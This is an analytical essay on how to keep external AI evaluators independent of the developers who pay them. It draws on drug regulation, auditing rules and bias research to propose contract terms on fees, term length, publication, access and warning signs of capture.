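Rival evaluators are useful even when companies cannot choose between them, as drug regulation shows. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which was already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and the comparison made the FDA's caution look wise. In the 1970s critics used a similar comparison against the FDA, pointing to heart drugs that British patients could get years before Americans. In both cases people could judge the FDA's decision against another regulator's, but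 a drug company could not ask the British regulator to decide for the American market.

The same separation is possible in AI. An outside body could assign developers to one of several IVOs, or at least control when a developer changes IVO. Two IVOs could sometimes examine the same question independently. Repeating a fifth of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would add roughly a fifth to the cost, which seems reasonable for finding out whether the first answer was reliable.

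### Competition between states and countries

States could repeat the competition between bank charters if they accepted one another's certificates. Connecticut's law calls for proposals on reciprocity with other states "where appropriate and advantageous". Reciprocity would spare developers from repeating the same evaluation in each state. But if ten states accepted one another's IVOs, a developer would need to satisfy only the most lenient IVO in the ten states. A state should therefore accept an outside certificate only if the issuing state enforces the same minimum and shares its files.

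The FRONTIER Act would largely prevent such competition by barring states from imposing new audit obligations on AI developers. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it is voluntary. But no state could require stricter audits if the federal government became lenient. OTS promoted its charter by advertising its power to override state lending laws, so a single national standard can also protect weak supervision.

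Moving to another country would be a less effective escape. The bill applies to any sufficiently large developer that does business in the United States, wherever its head office is. A bank could change its supervisor and keep its customers, but a developer would have to give up the American market to avoid the law altogether. But American evaluators might have no practical way to reach a model that a company trains and uses only abroad. Governments may also relax their rules to help their own companies against foreign rivals, even if no company threatens to move.

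According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. They may eventually agree to recognise one another's evaluators, as European countries do for medical devices. A manufacturer there can choose a private certifier in any member state and sell throughout the European Union. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and presented it to several certifiers. They reported that a Czech certifier saw no major obstacle to approving it.

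In 2017, the European Union tightened its rules to bar manufacturers from applying to two certifiers at once for the same assessment. A manufacturer must also tell a new certifier about any earlier refusal or withdrawn application, and a certifier must alert the others when a manufacturer withdraws before a decision. Countries that accept one another's AI evaluations could adopt the same rules, so that a developer could not leave a strict evaluator in one country and apply to one in another without the new evaluator knowing.

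## Writing the contract and watching for capture

Until a law creates a levy to fund evaluators or a body to assign them, some developers will hire and pay evaluators themselves, as Anthropic does with Accenture. A contract can limit what an evaluator loses by being strict, though it can't make the developer want a strict evaluator.

### What an auditor loses by reporting against a client

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, analysed that loss in two 1981 papers, *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* and *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*. She defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that the auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Discovery depends mostly on skill, and reporting depends on independence.

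An auditor's first year with a client is expensive, because the auditor has to learn how the business works. A rival would have to bear that cost again, and changing auditors also costs the client time and money. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its work costs without losing the client. This extra income lasts only as long as the client stays, so it is what the auditor stands to lose by reporting against the client. Leaving out interest, the sum is:

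*amount at stake = (yearly fee − yearly costs the auditor would save without the client) × years the client would otherwise stay*

Auditors often win clients by charging less than cost in the first year, and American regulators worried that this made auditors dependent on those clients. DeAngelo replied that the initial discount can't affect later decisions, because the auditor has already lost that money whatever it reports. An auditor that expects to make $1 million a year from a client for four more years has $4 million to lose, regardless of its first fee. Banning below-cost first contracts would therefore not remove the cause of the dependence, which is the income the auditor expects from keeping the client.

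DeAngelo also argued that large auditors are more independent. An auditor caught hiding a problem for one client may lose its other clients, so the more it earns from them, the more it risks by being lenient.

Arthur Andersen is an awkward case for this argument. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, less than 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did. Faculty's position inside Accenture is similar. The argument also assumes that the other clients want an honest auditor. If an evaluator's other clients are all AI developers, news that it went easy on one of them might attract business.

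### Payment, length and renewal

The fee should be a fixed sum that doesn't depend on the findings. Rules for American financial auditors already forbid fees that do, and SecureBio, which asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments, refuses funding that is contingent on results. The contract should also forbid bonuses for finishing before a model's launch date, because a serious finding could delay the launch. An evaluator keeps more of a fixed fee by doing less work, so the contract should specify a minimum amount of testing and set aside a reserve that the evaluator can use to follow up a serious problem.

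A developer that pays after the work is done can withhold the last payment while it argues about the report. Paying in advance avoids this. The developer could also put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it on fixed dates or when the evaluator delivers a report. This works only if the third party can release the money without the developer's approval.

Under a one-year contract, each report an evaluator writes can affect whether the developer renews. A term of three to five years is better, provided that the developer can't end it early without a good reason. Commercial contracts often let the customer cancel at 30 days' notice, which would leave the evaluator with only 30 days of security even under a five-year contract. An AI evaluation contract should instead list the grounds for ending it, such as a serious security breach by the evaluator, and let an arbitrator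 decide whether any of them applies.

Someone other than the developer's managers should decide whether to renew the evaluator's contract. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB after the Enron scandal, made a similar change for listed companies by requiring a committee of independent directors to appoint the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. These directors still represent the company, so this is a weaker safeguard than having an outside body assign the evaluator, but they are less likely than a product manager to care about a launch date.

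The Act requires the auditor's lead partner to change after five years, but it lets a company keep the same firm indefinitely. The PCAOB considered making companies change firms in 2011 but later dropped the idea. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, though it allows some extensions. For an AI evaluator, the simplest rule would be a long term with no renewal.

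### Other business, fee dependence and staff

Just over half of what Enron paid Andersen in 2000 was for work other than the audit. Sarbanes-Oxley later barred auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations and several other services. A contract with an AI evaluator should bar similar services, and also the sale of products built on the developer's models. To sign such a contract, Accenture would have to give up much of its work with Claude, and most other large consultancies would have to give up similar work. The rule would therefore shrink an already small supply of evaluators, at least at first.

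According to the Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments, outsiders may check a developer's tests, apply their own methods, or add expertise and staff that the developer lacks. An evaluator that helps design a developer's tests and later checks them is judging its own work, so the contract should not let one organisation do both.

The international ethics code for accountants gives a useful figure for a cap on fee dependence. If a listed company supplies more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, another accountant must review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five such years in a row, the firm must normally give up the client. American rules have no general cap of this kind.

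A 15 per cent cap would be hard for AI evaluators to meet. Five developers paying 15 per cent each would supply only 75 per cent of an evaluator's income, so the rest would have to come from donors, governments or other customers. The cap should also count donations from a developer's employees, or the evaluator should at least report them separately. Transluce publishes the total of such donations every year and labels any paid evaluation as paid, but its policy states no cap on either source of income.

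Evaluation staff need rules about taking jobs with developers and owning their shares. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance official worked on its audit at the firm within the previous year. An AI contract could go further and bar the developer from hiring anyone from the evaluation team for a year after they finish. Anyone who begins talks about a job should leave the team immediately, whether or not the talks lead to one. These limits would be a real sacrifice for the researchers, since a handful of developers offer many of the best jobs in their field.

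Nobody on the evaluation team should own shares in the developer or its close competitors. Apollo Research and Transluce both bar anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on that organisation's evaluation. A contract could also require anyone who recently left a developer to disclose any shares, options or deferred pay they still hold.

### Publication and access

The contract should let the developer see a report before publication but not approve it. In its pilot assessment of several companies, METR sent participants a draft a week before the planned publication date, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR told them the draft was for notice, not approval, and made minor edits in response.

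The contract should require the developer, within a fixed period such as 14 days, to mark the exact words it wants removed and give a reason from an agreed list. Including "intellectual property" on that list is risky because it can cover almost anything a developer knows about its own models. If the two sides disagree, someone with security clearance who works for neither should read the full text and decide.

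The evaluator also needs the right to tell readers how its report has been changed. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted METR's November assessment, and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. SecureBio has a similar rule and publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary. Directors should receive the full version, and so should any regulator with the power to demand it.

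Guaranteed payment is of little use without guaranteed access, because a developer could keep paying an evaluator but stop answering its questions. The contract should list the models, records and staff the evaluator can access, and automatically cover new models, including those the developer uses only internally. If the developer withdraws access, the evaluator should still receive its full fee and be free to report the withdrawal.

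The Frontier Model Forum's report is less definite. It describes developers engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing to the developer. A contract could let the evaluator start a new test after certain events, such as an accident or a large jump in a model's abilities.

METR's pilot gave participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without METR disclosing it. METR said that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the process. The option may have persuaded cautious companies to take part in a voluntary experiment. It would be a mistake as a standard contract term, because readers could not tell a company that had never agreed to an evaluation from one that withdrew when its evaluation went badly.

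### Bias without a bad motive

These terms reduce an evaluator's reasons to be lenient, but an evaluator can also be lenient without meaning to be. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) argues that most biased audits come from what it calls "moral seduction", not deliberate corruption. Auditors slowly come to interpret ambiguous evidence as their clients would, usually without noticing.

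Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein had described experimental evidence for this in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). In one experiment, participants read the same information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. The researchers then asked for their honest private estimates of the company's value and offered a reward for accuracy. The seller's auditors still gave values about 30 per cent higher on average than the buyer's auditors did.

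In a second experiment, 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting decisions. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 per cent more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. They had no real client and no contract to lose, so imagining themselves on the company's side was apparently enough to sway their judgment.

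These were short exercises, and real audit firms have reviewers and professional standards that might correct the bias. Ronald King's *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (2002) found that pressure from a group with its own norms could cancel the bias. King's participants were not auditing real companies either, so we don't know how large the bias is in practice. But AI evaluators may be especially prone to it, because many of their judgments are ambiguous and embedded staff spend months among the developer's employees.

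The contract can help by naming a client other than the developer's managers, such as the board's safety committee or the public. Each member of the evaluation team could also record a verdict before the developer comments. A colleague who has never worked inside the company could then review the evidence without knowing the team's conclusions.

### The evaluators' own standard

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, in December 2025. Anthropic wrote nine months later, when it hired Accenture, that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general, so both statements can be true.

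SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has described how it follows the standard on access, conflicts of interest, choice of methods, reporting and sensitive information. For example, it asks for versions of a model without safety filters so that it can test what the model could do if someone bypassed the filters. AEF-1 bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose relevant conflicts.

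The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter of 18 September, is stricter in several ways than the rules for auditors of American listed companies. The table compares the two.

| Subject | Financial auditors | The Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the evaluator | Independent directors | The developer, which should use several organisations |
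| Fees that depend on findings | Banned | Banned |
| Other business with the client | Many services banned | No significant commercial business |
| Job moves | One-year limit for top finance posts | Evaluators disclose and reduce conflicts |
| Publication | The company must publish the auditor's opinion | Findings and evidence, after redactions for a limited set of reasons |
| Access | Misleading an auditor is illegal | The same as the developer's senior staff who do similar work |
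| Protection after criticism | Public explanation when a company changes auditor | No retaliation, and funding that continues |

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture's business with Claude seems to breach the letter's condition on commercial ties. The letter's signatories include the heads of several evaluators, who would gain work if developers accepted it, but also academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter has no means of enforcement, and it doesn't specify how to protect an evaluator's funding after a critical report.

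Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies five gaps in AEF-1:

- Its employment question asks only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- It does not expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator.
- It is too relaxed about ties to family, friends and colleagues.
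- It can't prevent the hope of future access from influencing a current report.
- It lets donors to evaluators have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The employment gap is the easiest to close. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR's checklist for its November assessment of Anthropic recorded no simultaneous employment, although one evaluator had discussed a job with the company. METR disclosed the discussion elsewhere in the report, but a less careful evaluator could have answered the checklist question truthfully without ever mentioning it.

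Goodfire illustrates the gap on competitors. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The rule American heart associations use for their treatment guidelines might be better. A panel member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

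Bak-Coleman overstates the case by calling the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", since a loophole doesn't show that anyone's findings changed. The criticism about future access is the hardest to answer because disclosure forms can't remove evaluators' need for good relations, and METR's explanation of its silent exit option is direct evidence that this need affects how they work.

Disclosure can even make bias worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A rule that removes a conflict of interest is therefore safer than one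 that only requires disclosing it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose several such rules. They want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop for an auditor that accepts weaker ones. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. A body modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

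They also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. If an evaluator found a model safe with certain filters in place, the developer could not keep citing the finding after removing the filters. This clause would be easy to add to a contract and would stop a developer from relying on one favourable report for years.

### A client worth $6 million a year

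In this invented example, an evaluator has an income of $20 million a year, including $6 million from one developer. Its fee dependence is 30 per cent, twice the level at which the accountants' code requires a second review. Losing the developer would cut its costs by $4.5 million a year, so its yearly profit from the developer is $1.5 million. At the end of the first year, it has to decide whether to publish a harsh report. It expects to examine the developer for four more years, and it thinks the report would add 40 percentage points to the chance that the developer drops it at the first opportunity.

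| | One-year renewable contract | Five-year fixed contract |
|---|---|---|
| Income expected in years 2 to 5 | $24m | $24m |
| Expected loss of income from the harsh report | $9.6m | 0 |
| Expected loss of profit if the evaluator can cut its costs immediately | $2.4m | 0 |
| Expected loss of profit if it can't cut them for a year | $4.2m | 0 |

DeAngelo's theory is about profit, so $2.4 million is the best estimate of the pressure on an evaluator that can easily cut staff. But $4.2 million is more realistic for a small organisation that would have to keep paying specialists while it looked for other work.

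The zeros depend on the developer keeping to the contract and having already put the money in escrow. If it instead pays one year at a time, the evaluator might have to sue for the rest, which a small nonprofit may not be able to afford.

The five-year contract also moves the pressure to its final year. If the developer can then offer another five years, a harsh report would put $30 million at risk. If such a report again lowered the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, the expected loss of income would be $12 million, more than under the one-year contract at the start. This is the main reason to rule out a second term or let someone other than the developer decide on it.

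The remaining $14 million of the evaluator's income gives it a reason to be strict. Suppose that money comes from donors and governments that would leave if they caught the evaluator hiding a serious problem, and that it is as profitable as the developer's money. The evaluator would then gain financially from leniency only if the chance of exposure was below about 17 per cent (40 per cent of $6 million, divided by $14 million). If the developer paid $3 million instead, which is 15 per cent of the total, that threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. A cap on the developer's share therefore reduces the temptation to be lenient, but doesn't remove it if exposure is very unlikely.

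### Warning signs

Outsiders can check for capture only if the right records exist, so the contract should require both sides to keep them and publish as much of them as they safely can. The list pairs each warning sign with the records that would reveal it:

- The same finding appears in report after report without any consequence, as happened at Washington Mutual. The evaluator should keep a log of when it raised each problem, how the developer replied, and when the evaluator itself confirmed that the problem was fixed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.
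- Redactions remove the evidence for a conclusion and leave only the conclusion. METR's table of what it could and could not discuss is a good record of this. A director or regulator with the full report can also check whether the redactions fall mainly on unfavourable evidence.
- The scope of the work shrinks. Readers can compare the models, records and staff listed in successive contracts, along with any checks that the developer cancelled. A reduction soon after a critical report is more suspicious than one that the evaluator requested.
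- A developer does not renew a contract after criticism. A public register could list when each contract began and ended beside the conclusions of each report, so that readers could see whether a developer replaces its critics more often than its other evaluators.
- A second evaluator repeats some of the tests and keeps reaching harsher results. AI models can give different answers to the same question, so some disagreement is normal. But if honest errors are equally likely to be too lenient or too harsh, ten disagreements will all show leniency only about once in a thousand times.
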